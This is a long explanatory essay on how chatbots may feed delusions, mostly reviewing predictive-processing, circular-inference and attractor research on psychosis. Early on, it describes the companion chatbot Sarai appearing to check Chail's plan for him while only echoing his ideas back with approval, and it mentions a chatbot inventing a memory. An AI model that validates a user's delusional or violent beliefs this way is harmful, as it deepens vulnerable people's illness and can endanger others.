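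These roles are hard to distinguish from coincidence in individual cases. Torres had no psychiatric history, which suggests a catalyst, but he was also taking ketamine, a drug that can itself make the world seem unreal. Someone becoming ill may also withdraw from other people and talk to a chatbot more, in which case the illness would explain the long conversations.

Population figures alone don't show whether chatbots cause psychosis or mania. Nicholls and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 7 in every 10,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week may have symptoms of either. Among 900 million users that would be 630,000 people, but some people in any group that large would have these symptoms without a chatbot. Researchers would need to know whether the rate is higher than among similar people who don't use chatbots, and whether users' symptoms began before they used ChatGPT.

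### A delusion shared between a person and a machine

Osler argues that a delusion can belong to the user and the chatbot together, so asking what the chatbot did to the user may be the wrong approach. The argument starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can include tools and other people as well as a brain. In a well-known example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, keeps addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. Some philosophers say the notebook is part of Otto's memory. Osler holds that a tool can be part of a person's thinking to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how much the person uses and trusts it and how closely it fits them.

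A chatbot can meet these conditions better than a notebook does. If Otto relied on one and it listed a made-up museum among his favourite places, he would "remember" a museum that never existed. Osler would attribute that error to the whole process of remembering, which includes both Otto and the chatbot.

Chail's case is different because the false belief was his own. Sarai stored and developed his plan as a notebook might, but it also answered like a companion. People often check what is real by asking someone else, for example whether they can hear a noise too. A friend would probably have objected to Chail's ideas, but Osler argues that Sarai could seem to provide this kind of check while only repeating them back to him with approval.

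A critic could accept all of this and still say that the delusion was Chail's alone. A psychiatric assessment after his arrest found that he was psychotic and heard voices, and something can strengthen a belief without being part of it.

The two views suggest different outcomes when a person loses access to the chatbot. If the chatbot held part of the delusion, losing it should leave the belief vaguer and less stable, as Otto would be lost without his notebook. If it only helped to form the belief, the person could keep all of it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, which separated many users from the same chatbot at about the same time. Researchers could reasonably test the two views by following users who had built delusions with it and comparing those who moved to another chatbot with those who stopped using chatbots.

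## How predictive processing explains delusions

Most people with delusions have no one who shares the belief, so psychiatrists also need to explain how a person forms and keeps a delusion alone. Predictive processing, the theory that the brain predicts its input and revises its beliefs when the predictions fail, offers one of the most developed explanations. Its central idea comes from the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who argued that the brain infers the causes of its sensations using what it has already learned.

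### A rule for revising beliefs

The brain, in this theory, compares what it expected with what it observed. The difference is the prediction error, and the belief moves by a fraction of that error:

new belief = old belief + [sensory precision / (sensory precision + prior precision)] × prediction error.

Precision is the reliability the brain assigns to the observation or the prior, defined as one divided by the variance. Suppose someone expects a value of 0 and observes 10. With a sensory precision of 1 and a prior precision of 4, the belief moves 1/5 of the way to the observation, to 2. If the precisions are swapped, it moves 4/5 of the way, to 8.

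Precision depends on the situation. *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis* (Haarsma, Kok and Browning, 2022) gives the example of a person who is expecting to meet someone. If rain blurs their view, their expectation counts for more, and they are more likely to see a figure in the rain.

A strong prior slows learning but doesn't stop it. Each update adds the sensory precision to the prior precision, so in the first case the belief after n observations of the value 10 is 10n/(4 + n). This gives 2 after one observation, 5 after four and 9 after 36. A strong prior alone therefore can't explain why a belief survives years of contrary evidence.

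Beliefs in the theory also form a hierarchy. Low levels predict simple features such as edges and sounds, and high levels hold abstract beliefs, such as what other people intend. Each level sends predictions to the level below it and receives the errors in those predictions. Because each level has its own precisions, a person could have weak expectations about sounds and very strong ones about people's motives.

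### Why trivial events start to seem important

Sterzer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis*, describe a standard account in which the brain gives too little weight, or precision, to its prior beliefs, too much to its sensory input, or both. Ordinary events then produce large prediction errors. A stranger's glance or a passing car seems to mean something, although the person can't say what. Psychiatrists call this aberrant salience. The delusion forms as an explanation for these experiences, such as that the neighbours are spying.

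Parts of this account are much older. In 1974 the psychologist Brendan Maher argued that delusions begin with disturbed perception, in which the brain fails to combine its input with learned expectations. In 2003 the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed that excess dopamine makes unimportant events seem significant, and the person then looks for an explanation. Predictive processing adds a calculation that could, in principle, connect these ideas and explain several symptoms together.

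Some of the evidence Sterzer and colleagues review comes from illusions, which depend on prior expectations. Most people see the hollow side of a mask as an ordinary face because they strongly expect faces to bulge outwards. People with schizophrenia are less susceptible to this illusion. They are also worse at following a smoothly moving target with their eyes, but better at tracking unpredictable changes in its motion.

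In another test, people press on their own finger, trying to match the force a machine has just applied. Most press too hard, because the brain predicts the feeling of its own action and partly cancels it. Corlett, Honey and Fletcher (2016) report in *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* that people with schizophrenia match the force more accurately. The tasks on which patients do better are the most persuasive part of this evidence, because poor attention or sedation from medication would normally make people do worse.

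Learning experiments connect surprise to beliefs more directly. Participants first learn that one food, say apples, gives a patient an allergic reaction, and then see the same reaction after the patient eats apples and bananas together. The apples already predict the reaction, so it should not be surprising, and participants have no reason to blame the bananas. Corlett and Fletcher (2015) found in *Delusions and prediction error* that, among 17 healthy people, the more someone blamed the second food, the more magical beliefs they tended to hold (correlation 0.5). With so few people, the true correlation could be close to zero or much higher than 0.5.

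In patients with a first episode of psychosis, the strength of a similar inappropriate response in the right frontal cortex correlated with the severity of their unusual beliefs. Critics objected that the trials in some of these brain-imaging studies differed in other ways besides how surprising they were. Corlett and Fletcher concede that no single comparison isolates prediction error, and they rely on earlier experiments in which the same region responded to surprise.

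Not every study finds a disturbance. *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals* (2024) reports that patients with schizophrenia combined information from different senses largely as other people did. But the sample was too small to detect anything but large differences, and the patients were medicated and past the acute phase, so the result doesn't rule out a disturbance when delusions first form.

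### Why delusions should be easy to give up

The standard account explains how a delusion begins much better than why it persists. If the brain gives too much weight to new input and too little to its own beliefs, it should drop a delusion as readily as it formed it. For example, with a sensory precision of 4 and a prior precision of 1, an observation of 10 moves the belief from 0 to 8. If the precisions stay the same, a single contrary observation of 0 then lowers it to 1.6.

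Corlett and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of their theory, published in 2007, explained how people acquire beliefs too easily, which made the stubbornness of delusions harder to understand. Researchers have since proposed several solutions to this problem.

### Strong beliefs above weak perceptions

One solution puts the weak priors at low levels of the hierarchy and abnormally strong ones at high levels. Sterzer and colleagues suggest that a brain with unreliable perceptions may compensate by relying more on abstract beliefs. A high-level delusion could then shape perception to fit itself. Strong expectations can create perceptions even in healthy people. *Errors or Adaptations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were led to expect the song "White Christmas" but were played only white noise, and some reported hearing the song.

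*Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis* (Haarsma, Knolle and colleagues, 2020) tested priors at two levels in 30 people with first-episode psychosis, 29 people at clinical risk of psychosis and 32 healthy controls. Participants heard a mixture of "ba" and "da" and said which sound was stronger. In one task they watched a face whose lips formed one of the syllables, which creates a perceptual expectation. In the other they first saw written letters that they had learned to associate with a sound, which creates a more cognitive expectation. After each answer, the computer added more of the syllable the participant had not chosen, until they could hardly tell which was stronger. The further the expectation shifted this balance point, the stronger the prior.

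The first-episode group relied more on the written letters than either of the other groups did, by a little over 0.6 standard deviations, which supports the idea of strong high-level priors. But these patients did not have weak low-level priors. Lip movements shifted their balance point by 0.44 on average, compared with 0.37 for controls and 0.28 for the at-risk group. Only the difference between the first-episode and at-risk groups was statistically reliable. Medication could have contributed to that difference, because 17 of the first-episode patients were taking antipsychotics, compared with three of the at-risk group.

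Other evidence for strong high-level priors comes from people who have no diagnosis but are prone to psychosis. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal are related to psychosis* (2024) found that these people held on more to their first beliefs in a task where every piece of evidence was easy to see. But *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures* (2026) found that the changes in inference varied with the task, so a result from one experiment may not describe how a person reasons in general.

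Lincoln and colleagues object that this solution doesn't explain why precision should go wrong at one level and not at another, or even go wrong in opposite directions. They say it also leaves unexplained why the person doesn't develop many other distorted beliefs. They also point to Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced a loved one. Some people with this delusion briefly realise that it is false. If high-level beliefs shape perception, this realisation should change how the loved one seems to them, but the insight doesn't last.

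Sterzer and colleagues partly explain why some beliefs are affected and others are not. Nobody can observe another person's intentions directly, so beliefs about intentions depend more on priors than beliefs about objects do. A person whose predictions about others keep failing may also come to see other people as unreliable, including anyone who argues against the delusion. This account fits persecutory delusions well, but it doesn't explain how a high-level belief becomes excessively precise. Circular inference and attractor models of brain networks are two attempts to explain that.

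### Does recalling a belief strengthen it?

Another explanation is that the same faulty prediction errors that create a delusion also strengthen the memory of it. A recalled memory can become changeable for a while before the brain stores it again, a process called reconsolidation. This process competes with extinction, in which an animal or person learns that a cue no longer predicts what it used to. In a study of crabs that Corlett and Fletcher describe, clearly contradicting a fear memory led to extinction, whereas reactivating the memory without contradicting it made it stronger.

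Corlett, Cambridge and colleagues (2013), in *Ketamine Effects on Memory Reconsolidation Favor a Learning Model of Delusions*, used ketamine, which can briefly produce experiences resembling early psychosis, to test this idea in people. They recruited 18 healthy volunteers and later excluded one. On the first day, the volunteers saw two pictures of spiders 30 times each. A loud noise followed one picture 70% of the time and never followed the other. On the second day, they received an infusion of either ketamine or a placebo and saw the picture that the noise had followed once more, without the noise. On the third day, with no drug or noise, they saw both pictures another 20 times while the researchers measured rises in their skin conductance, a sign of arousal. At least a month later, the volunteers repeated all three days with new pictures and the other infusion.

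On the third day, the volunteers' skin responded more strongly to the picture they had seen under ketamine than to the one they had seen under placebo. They also rated it more arousing, but not more unpleasant. Those who had the most perceptual disturbances on ketamine, such as background noises seeming louder, tended to show the largest increase in skin response (correlation 0.74).

Ketamine can be unpleasant, so the volunteers might simply have associated the picture with a bad experience. The researchers tested this in a smaller study, in which eight other people learned that pictures predicted sips of juice. The day after the ketamine session, these people sucked harder on the tube when they saw the picture they had seen under the drug. An unpleasant association should have had the opposite effect.

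The main experiment had no condition in which volunteers received ketamine without seeing the picture that predicted the noise, so it can't show that recalling the memory was necessary. The juice study included a reward picture that the volunteers did not see under ketamine, and the drug had less effect on their response to it, but eight people are too few to establish that recall was necessary. Corlett and colleagues later reported that ketamine also strengthened reactivated fear memories in rodents. Still, a learned response to a picture of a spider is very different from a belief about one's neighbours, and most people on ketamine know that their strange experiences come from the drug.

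If the idea is right, arguing with someone about a delusion could strengthen it by bringing it to mind. But Lincoln and colleagues note that researchers still don't know when a reminder will lead to reconsolidation instead of extinction, and that some think reconsolidation can help extinguish a fear. A theory of delusions would need to predict which happens when a friend or therapist questions the belief.

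### A brain that learns to ignore surprise

Weak and strong priors may not contradict each other if they belong to different stages of the illness. Sterzer and colleagues note that delusions are often still malleable in early psychosis but highly fixed in chronic patients.

Corlett and colleagues suggested in 2016 how the first stage, in which the brain learns too fast and forms a delusion, could lead to the second, in which it learns too slowly to give the delusion up. The brain seems to track how variable its prediction errors are as well as how large they are. If surprises keep coming whatever the brain predicts, it may treat them as noise and learn less from each one. This corresponds to lower sensory precision in the formula. Suppose sensory precision drops from 4 to 0.25 after the delusion has formed, while prior precision stays at 1. A contrary observation of 0 then lowers a belief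 of 8 only to 6.4, instead of to 1.6.

This explains the change with a single number, but it also predicts that someone who has stopped learning from surprise should have trouble learning anything new. People with Capgras delusion can often learn about other things well, so the slower learning would have to affect only the part of the hierarchy that contains the delusion. Haarsma, Knolle and colleagues compared different people at different stages, so to test the idea, researchers would need to follow the same people from the first symptoms onwards. Medication could also change how patients learn over time.

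A delusion may also persist because it makes a confusing world bearable. Lancellotta and Bortolotti (2019), in *Are clinical delusions adaptive?*, discuss a comparison with a shear pin, a metal pin that breaks when a boat's propeller hits a log, so that the engine survives. Some researchers think that a delusion allows a learning system to keep working when constant prediction errors would otherwise overwhelm it. Even a frightening explanation may be easier to live with than unexplained fear. Lincoln and colleagues find it plausible that such relief rewards a person for holding the belief, but they note that delusions also bring distress, isolation and loss of work.

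### How a delusion absorbs the evidence against it

A man with Capgras delusion, who believes an impostor has replaced his wife, may conclude that relatives who greet her warmly are part of the plot. Corlett and colleagues call this the elasticity of delusions. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning can produce the same result.

Suppose the man is 99% sure that his wife is an impostor. He thinks that if she is one, there is a 10% chance his relatives are in on the plot. They would hug his real wife 95% of the time. They would hug an impostor just as often if they were in on the plot, but only 5% of the time if they were not. After one hug, his confidence that she is an impostor falls to 94%. After three it is 91%, and it stays there however many more hugs he sees. Meanwhile, his confidence that his relatives are in on the plot has risen from 10% to 91%.

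The first hug counted against the delusion, but later ones hardly do, because a family of conspirators would hug her as often as a family greeting the real wife. The contrary evidence has mostly created a second false belief that protects the first. The delusion can therefore become more elaborate even if the man weighs evidence correctly. But the calculation starts with him already 99% sure of something extremely unlikely, and most people who had an odd feeling about their wife would never become that sure.

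### One fault or two?

The two-factor theory tries to explain why a man with Capgras delusion believes that an impostor has replaced his wife. The first factor is an abnormal experience that suggests the content of the delusion. The man recognises his wife's face, but his body does not respond to her in the usual way, so she doesn't feel familiar, which would make sense if she were an impostor. The second factor is a failure to evaluate beliefs, which prevents him from rejecting such an improbable idea. One version of the theory, as Lincoln and colleagues describe it, attributes this failure to damage in the right frontal cortex.

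The main strength of the two-factor theory is that it separates the abnormal experience from the delusional belief, since a person can lack the feeling of familiarity without believing in an impostor. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* (2024) calls the two-factor approach probably the current orthodoxy, although one of its authors argues that an abnormal experience alone should be the default explanation. Theorists also disagree about whether the second factor is a bias, a lasting deficit or an occasional lapse in an ability the person still has.

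A general inability to reject improbable beliefs also seems too broad to explain delusions. Lancellotta and Bortolotti describe people who take their own reflection for a stranger but may make no other implausible claims. If these people were unable to reject improbable beliefs, they should have accepted other strange ideas too. The predictive-processing account has the same problem when it attributes delusions to abnormally strong high-level priors.

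Corlett and Fletcher reply that a single mechanism can produce both factors. In predictive processing, perceptions and beliefs are both inferences, and the brain uses prediction errors to revise both. A disturbance at a low level would produce the abnormal experience. A disturbance at a high level would disrupt belief evaluation, because evaluating a belief also means checking whether it violates other expectations. On this view, the two-factor theory describes the same disorder at a different level of explanation.

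*A cognitive account of belief* (2015) expresses some doubt about the prediction-error account, noting that it still seems to use one mechanism to form a delusion and another to maintain it. Sterzer and colleagues also allow that weak priors and over-precise input might be separate faults. The dispute is therefore partly about how to count the faults, since one kind of calculation can fail in two places for different reasons. It would become a factual dispute if researchers could correct the disturbance in perception and see whether belief evaluation also recovered. If the two-factor theory is right, the person should still be unusually bad at rejecting improbable ideas even after the correction.

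### Could any result count against the theory?

Many critics think that predictive processing is too flexible. Haarsma and colleagues argue in their 2022 review that it can explain the same finding in several ways. The update rule shows why. Suppose both precisions are normally 1, so an observation of 10 moves a belief from 0 to 5. There are then two ways to make the brain overreact and two ways to make it underreact:

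| Change | Sensory precision | Prior precision | New belief | Precision of the new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| More precise input | 4 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Weaker prior | 1 | 0.25 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Less precise input | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Stronger prior | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

An experimenter who sees only that the belief reached 8 can't tell whether the input was too precise or the prior too weak. Going by the last column, asking people how confident they are could help, but only if their reports were accurate. The 2022 review recommends brain scans that can distinguish the layers of the cortex, because predictions and prediction errors probably travel through different layers.

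The problem gets worse when the theory has many levels, each with its own precisions. Recent publications disagree even about the direction of the basic fault. *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* (2024) describes the usual view as too much precision for sensory evidence relative to priors. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* (2026) says that people with schizophrenia may place too much weight on priors and too little on sensory input. *Predictive coding in psychopathology* (Alotaibi, 2026) leaves open both the direction of the disturbance and whether the theory describes a mechanism or only redescribes symptoms.

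Studies of people at risk of psychosis have suggested both weak and strong perceptual priors. In the experiment by Haarsma, Knolle and colleagues, the at-risk group relied slightly less on lip movements than controls did, which suggests weak priors, although the difference was not reliable. *Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content* (2026) tested more than 800 adolescents and young adults. Those at clinical risk reported more faces and speech in degraded images and sounds, which the paper interprets as a sign of strong priors. The tasks differ, so both interpretations could be correct. But proponents of a theory that allows either result need to say beforehand which tasks should reveal weak priors and which should reveal strong ones.

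Sterzer and colleagues defend predictive processing as a general framework that is useful because it produces specific, testable models. Such models sometimes fail. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (2025) simulated several possible causes of hallucinations and found that a simple strong prior, modeled as slow learning, did not meet its criteria. A bias present only at the start did not fit the data either, because an observer who learned normally would gradually lose it, whereas the patients' bias persisted.

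Tests of this kind are still rare for the persistence of delusions. Lincoln and colleagues reviewed 74 models that address persistence, 18 of them based on Bayesian inference, and found only two that focused on it. Many of the proposed causes correlate with delusions, but no model had full empirical support. For models that attribute persistence to a lasting deficit or bias, they called for evidence that reducing the deficit or bias also weakens the delusion, but they knew of no study that had shown this.

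## Experiments on over-counted evidence and unstable beliefs in psychosis

A belief could become too strong because the brain counts the same information more than once, or because beliefs are attractors in networks of neurons and illness changes how easily the brain moves into and out of them. Researchers have tested both ideas with games in which people with psychosis judge where a fish or a bead came from.

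### How an echo becomes evidence

Suppose a man tells a colleague a rumour and hears it back from her a week later. If he has forgotten that he told her, he will take her words as confirmation, although he has learned nothing new. Similarly, when two brain areas send signals to each other, the same evidence could be counted more than once. Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017) call this circular inference in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*.

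A sensory area of the brain sends evidence up to an area that holds more abstract beliefs, and that area sends expectations back down. Those expectations are partly based on the evidence the sensory area sent. If the brain treats this returning evidence as prior knowledge, it counts the same evidence more than once, and people come to expect what they see. An expectation can also travel down, excite the sensory area and return as if it were evidence from the senses, so that people see things because they expect them.

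Most long-range connections in the brain are excitatory, so an area's own message should often echo back to it. Normally, inhibition cancels the predictable part of a signal, including these echoes. If inhibition is too weak relative to excitation, the echoes get through.

Angeletos Chrysaitis, Jardri and colleagues (2021), in *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits*, give a simplified formula for a choice between two possibilities. Let P be the log-odds from the prior, S the log-odds from the evidence and C the log-odds of the final belief:

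I = F(aP) + F(bS)

C = F(P + I) + F(S + I).

I is the echo, and a and b set how strongly the prior and the evidence echo. I appears twice in the second line because it distorts both the prior and the evidence. F discounts for imperfect trust by changing a probability p into wp + (1 − w)(1 − p), where w is 1 for a source the person trusts completely and 0.5 for one the person ignores. The prior and the evidence each have a separate w.

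With complete trust, F changes nothing, and the formula reduces to C = (1 + 2a)P + (1 + 2b)S. Suppose the prior is even and an observation is four times as likely under one possibility as under the other, so S is 1.39. Without an echo, the belief reaches 80%. If b is 0.5, the observation counts twice, which gives log-odds of 2.77, or odds of 16 to 1, and a belief of 94%. If b is 1, it counts three times, and the belief reaches 98%.

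### The fisher task

Jardri and colleagues tested this model on 25 people with schizophrenia and 25 healthy controls, who judged which of two lakes a fisherman's red fish came from. Participants first saw two baskets for one second. The sizes of the baskets showed how much the fisherman preferred each lake, which served as the prior. Participants then saw the sensory evidence, which was a picture of the two lakes with 50 fish in each. The lakes had opposite proportions of red and black fish, such as 80% red in one and 20% red in the other. The picture stayed on the screen until participants clicked on a scale that ran from certainty about the left lake to certainty about the right. Each participant answered 240 such questions.

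The researchers compared three models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each free parameter:

| Model | What it does | Free parameters per person | BIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | Adds the prior and the evidence | 0 | 8,464 |
| Weighted Bayes | Discounts each for imperfect trust, then adds them | 2 | 5,293 |
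| Circular inference | Also adds the echo | 4 | 1,220 |

Circular inference beat weighted Bayes by only 417 points among the controls, so most of its overall lead of 4,073 points seems to come from the patients.

Weighted Bayes fails because distrust can only weaken a source. If the log-odds of the evidence rise by 1, the log-odds of the belief can rise by at most 1, but the patients' beliefs rose by more when the lakes were almost evenly matched. The fish also had a larger effect when the baskets were similar in size, whereas the effects of two independent sources should simply add up.

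According to the fitted model, patients over-counted the sensory evidence much more than controls did. They gave the prior information from the baskets less weight, but did not over-count it any more than controls. Patients who over-counted the sensory evidence more had more severe positive symptoms, such as hallucinations and delusions (correlation 0.45), and the correlation with delusions alone was 0.61. Patients who over-counted the prior information more had more severe negative symptoms, such as emotional withdrawal (0.51). These correlations are uncertain because the group was small and the researchers tested many symptoms.

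The controls also showed some circularity, so a moderate amount isn't necessarily a sign of illness. In controls, over-counting was not clearly related to delusion-like beliefs.

Angeletos Chrysaitis and colleagues describe a later study of 35 patients and 40 controls that also found more over-counting of sensory evidence in the patients. Their own study concerned autism, which researchers have also linked to weak inhibition. They gave an online version of the fisher task to 176 people, 21 of whom reported an autism diagnosis, and found no relationship between over-counting and autistic traits or diagnosis. The range of autistic traits was only slightly wider than in the general population, so this was a fairly weak test. But if the result holds, weak inhibition alone can't produce the pattern seen in schizophrenia.

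### Other explanations for the patients' answers

Someone who habitually clicks closer to the ends of the scale than their belief warrants would also seem to over-count, and none of the three models accounts for this habit. But if the habit fully explained the results, patients should have responded too strongly to the baskets as well as the fish. They instead gave the baskets low weight, which could be because they had to remember them after they disappeared and the lakes came up. People with poorer working memory gave the baskets less weight, but working memory was unrelated to over-counting.

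The finding that the groups did not differ in over-counted priors is also less certain than it seems. Angeletos Chrysaitis and colleagues simulated participants with known parameters and checked whether the fitting procedure could recover those parameters from 130 trials. The estimates correlated with the true values at 0.71 for over-counted evidence but only 0.54 for over-counted priors. Jardri and colleagues used more trials, which should help, but they could still have missed a modest difference between the groups.

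Over-counting evidence does not explain why delusions persist, because people would over-count contrary evidence too. Over-precise sensory input has the same problem. Over-counting the prior would protect an existing belief, but patients and controls did not differ in this. Each question in the fisher task was also separate from the others, so the task could not show whether a belief outlasted the evidence for it.

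### When an echo sustains itself

When the two lakes were identical, patients with extreme over-counting clicked near one end of the scale or the other, apparently at random, instead of in the middle. In the model, their loops amplify tiny fluctuations into near-certainty. The toy chatbot with a weight of 4 amplified a small lean in much the same way.

The fitted formula includes a fixed amount of over-counting. Suppose instead that the echo itself echoes, and that each trip round the loop returns a fraction g of the signal. The evidence then counts as

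S(1 + g + g² + …) = S/(1 − g).

The evidence counts twice if g is 0.5 and ten times if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. The loop can then sustain the belief after the evidence has gone, and the belief stops growing only when something else limits it, such as how fast neurons can fire. The same loop can therefore produce over-counting when g is below 1 and an attractor when g is 1 or more.

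This kind of loop could also occur between people. *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference* models a shared delusion as an absorbing attractor, a state the pair stays in once they enter it. It treats circular inference as the complementary process within a single brain.

### Shallow basins

In attractor models of the brain, a memory is a group of neurons that excite one another strongly enough to keep firing after the cue that started them has gone. A memory with a deeper basin of attraction is harder to dislodge. *A Dynamical Systems Hypothesis of Schizophrenia* (Loh, Rolls and Deco, 2007) proposed that these basins are too shallow in schizophrenia. Randomness in the neurons' firing can then push the network from one state to another.

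They simulated such a network and slightly weakened two kinds of connection, excitatory ones that use NMDA receptors and inhibitory ones that use the transmitter GABA:

| Change | Stability of an active memory | Stability of the resting state |
|---|---|---|
| NMDA currents reduced by 4.5% | Much lower | Slightly higher |
| GABA currents reduced by 9% | Higher | Slightly lower |
| Both | Lower | Lower |

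Weaker excitation and weaker inhibition did not cancel each other out. With both changes, the network sometimes recalled a memory without a cue, and its activity wandered between memories. Loh and colleagues relate this to hallucinations and delusions. They propose that thoughts would move too easily to weakly related thoughts, and that over time the brain might learn these connections as false beliefs. In this theory, instability starts a delusion, so learning has to explain why it persists.

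### What the beads task measures

If basins are shallow, patients should abandon beliefs too easily. Researchers often study this with the beads task, in which one jar contains mostly blue beads and another mostly green. Participants see beads drawn from one jar and have to work out which jar it is. In one version, they estimate the probability that the beads come from each jar after every bead.

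A simple formula describes how such estimates could change:

new log-odds = r × old log-odds + s × evidence from the new bead.

An ideal reasoner has r = 1 and s = 1. Suppose the jars are 80% and 20% blue, s is 1, and someone sees four blue beads followed by a green one:

| r | Odds on the mostly blue jar after four blue beads | Odds after the green bead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
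| 0.8 | 60 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 256 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 1.2 | about 1,700 to 1 | about 1,900 to 1 |

When r is below 1, the belief weakens between beads. Beads that agree add less than they should, and a surprising bead has too much effect, as expected with shallow basins. When r is 1.2, the belief strengthens so much between beads that the person is more certain after the contrary bead than before it, which crudely models a delusion as a deep attractor.

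*Evidence for unstable attractor dynamics in inference* looked for shallow basins in beads-task data from two datasets, of 80 and 167 people. Participants included people with schizophrenia, people with other psychiatric conditions and healthy controls. A model with unstable beliefs fitted every group best, including the healthy controls. In both datasets, people with schizophrenia had less stable beliefs and gave more random answers than healthy controls, and belief instability correlated with randomness. The theory predicts this correlation because noise should move a network with shallow basins more easily. But confusion or inattention might also make participants' beliefs look unstable and their answers look random.

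People with other psychiatric conditions resembled those with schizophrenia while they were unwell, but not after they had recovered. Instability may therefore be a sign of acute illness in general and not of delusions in particular.

Deserno (2020) found something similar using a game where the best choice sometimes changed. The 46 medicated patients began with a stronger belief than the 43 controls that their environment was volatile. People who expect the rules to keep changing have a reason to give up their beliefs quickly.

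### Stronger delusions and firmer beliefs

In an older version of the beads task, participants draw as many beads as they like before they guess which jar the beads come from. People with schizophrenia tend to draw fewer than others, which psychologists call jumping to conclusions. But studies have not consistently found that people with worse delusions draw fewer beads. Participants in the older studies usually had no money at stake, so some may have stopped early just to finish sooner.

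Baker, Konova and colleagues, in *A distinct inferential mechanism for delusions in schizophrenia*, therefore used a task that discouraged hasty guesses. Participants started each round with $30, paid 30 cents for each bead and lost $15 for a wrong guess. The task lasted at least half an hour however quickly they guessed. The final sample included 24 patients, 11 of whom were not taking antipsychotic medication.

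Patients with more severe delusions drew more beads when the jars were hard to tell apart, and they guessed more accurately. The beliefs they formed from the early beads also influenced their later estimates more strongly. In the formula, r was higher in patients with more severe delusions (correlation 0.46), while s had no reliable relationship with severity. Baker and colleagues attribute the extra draws to slower updating, although in their model the same influence of early beliefs could lead to fewer draws if the beads came in a different order.

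Schizophrenia itself had the opposite effect. When the researchers adjusted for the severity of delusions, patients as a group drew fewer beads than controls. This difference disappeared when they also adjusted for other factors, particularly socio-economic status, but the effect of delusions remained.

However, it is correct to hold on to the evidence from early beads in this task, because the jar never changes during a round and the first bead is as informative as the last. Someone whose beliefs leak less will therefore reason better. Pfuhl and Tjelmeland likewise note in *Who's more Bayesian?* that patients with delusions can be closer to Bayes' rule than other people on tasks of this kind. An experiment can distinguish a rigid belief from a good use of old evidence only if the truth changes while people are forming their beliefs.

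### When the truth changes

Murphy, Krkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal*, gave such a task to 90 people from the general population. They told participants that two footballers with poor aim were kicking balls at different goals. Marks on a screen showed where up to ten balls landed, and participants had to say who had kicked the last one. After each kick, there was a one in ten chance that the players would swap, so later balls deserved more weight.

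The researchers compared the 18 people who reported the most psychotic experiences with the 18 who reported the fewest. Both groups gave later balls more weight, but the psychosis-prone group did so less. Murphy and colleagues consider this consistent with stronger attractors in the cortex, which would mean deeper basins rather than shallow ones. However, the psychosis-prone group also made noisier decisions, which fits instability better. The differences between the groups were generally small.

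*Neural correlates of uncertainty processing in psychosis spectrum disorder* (Fromm, Wieland and colleagues, 2025) also found that patients' beliefs were slow to change. In the study, 19 patients and 40 controls tried to catch bags dropped by a hidden helicopter. Wind scattered the bags a little, and the helicopter occasionally moved. A good player should adjust only slightly after an ordinary drop, but go almost all the way to the new location after the helicopter moves.

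Averaged over all drops, patients and controls adjusted by similar amounts. After the helicopter had moved, patients adjusted 75% of the way to the new location and controls 84%, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency among patients to expect change. Patients also made less use of the probability that the helicopter had moved, but this difference was no longer reliable once Fromm and colleagues accounted for verbal memory and processing speed. Slower thinking could therefore explain part of what looks like a rigid belief.

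### Why the results disagree

The evidence is mixed on whether a delusion is a deep attractor. In two sets of beads data and Deserno's game, beliefs seem less stable in people with schizophrenia, but studies by Baker, Murphy, Fromm and their colleagues suggest that beliefs are firmer in people with delusions or psychotic experiences.

The stage of illness might explain the difference. Beliefs may be unstable during acute illness and become rigid later, which would match the clinical observation that delusions harden with time. But Murphy's psychosis-prone group already held on to early beliefs, even though only one member reported a past psychosis. Among Baker's patients, length of illness was unrelated to the severity of their delusions or the number of beads they drew.

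Studies could also disagree because they measure different levels of belief, if psychosis weakens expectations about sensations but strengthens abstract beliefs. But that can't explain why two studies that used the beads task disagree, since both measured beliefs at the same level.

The best-supported explanation is that a diagnosis of schizophrenia and the severity of delusions have different effects. Baker and colleagues found that the two had opposite effects in the same experiment. A study that only compares patients with controls would combine these effects, and could find unstable beliefs on average even if the most delusional patients had the firmest beliefs. The main weakness of this explanation is that it depends heavily on data from 24 patients. It also has to account for Jardri and colleagues' finding that more delusional patients over-counted current evidence. Baker and colleagues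 suggest that those patients may have started with strong expectations that stopped them from taking in the information from the baskets.

Both sides could also be right about different beliefs. A person whose basins are mostly shallow might move between ideas until they reached one with an unusually deep basin, and then stay there. They would change their mind easily about beads and lakes but not about being followed. All of these experiments used neutral material, and most measured beliefs that lasted only seconds or minutes, so they could have missed this. Giving the same patients both a neutral version of a task and one close to the subject of their delusion would test it.

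None of the experiments tested whether a belief returns after contrary evidence has dislodged it, as it must to be an attractor in the strict sense. Therapists already discuss contrary evidence with patients, so researchers could measure a patient's conviction before such a session and several times over the following days. If the delusion is an attractor, conviction should fall during the session and then rise again, even if the patient encounters no new evidence for the delusion. If the brain only over-counts evidence, conviction should not change after the session until new evidence arrives.

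## Comparing the two mechanisms part by part

A brain and a language model both combine what they already expect with what has just arrived. Theories of delusion locate the fault in particular parts of that process, such as the weight given to new input or the loop between brain areas, so a comparison with models has to look at each part. The brain column of this table follows predictive-processing theories, which critics dispute:

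| Part | Brain | Language model in a conversation | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of priors | A lifetime of learning, which continues | Training, which has ended | Fairly close |
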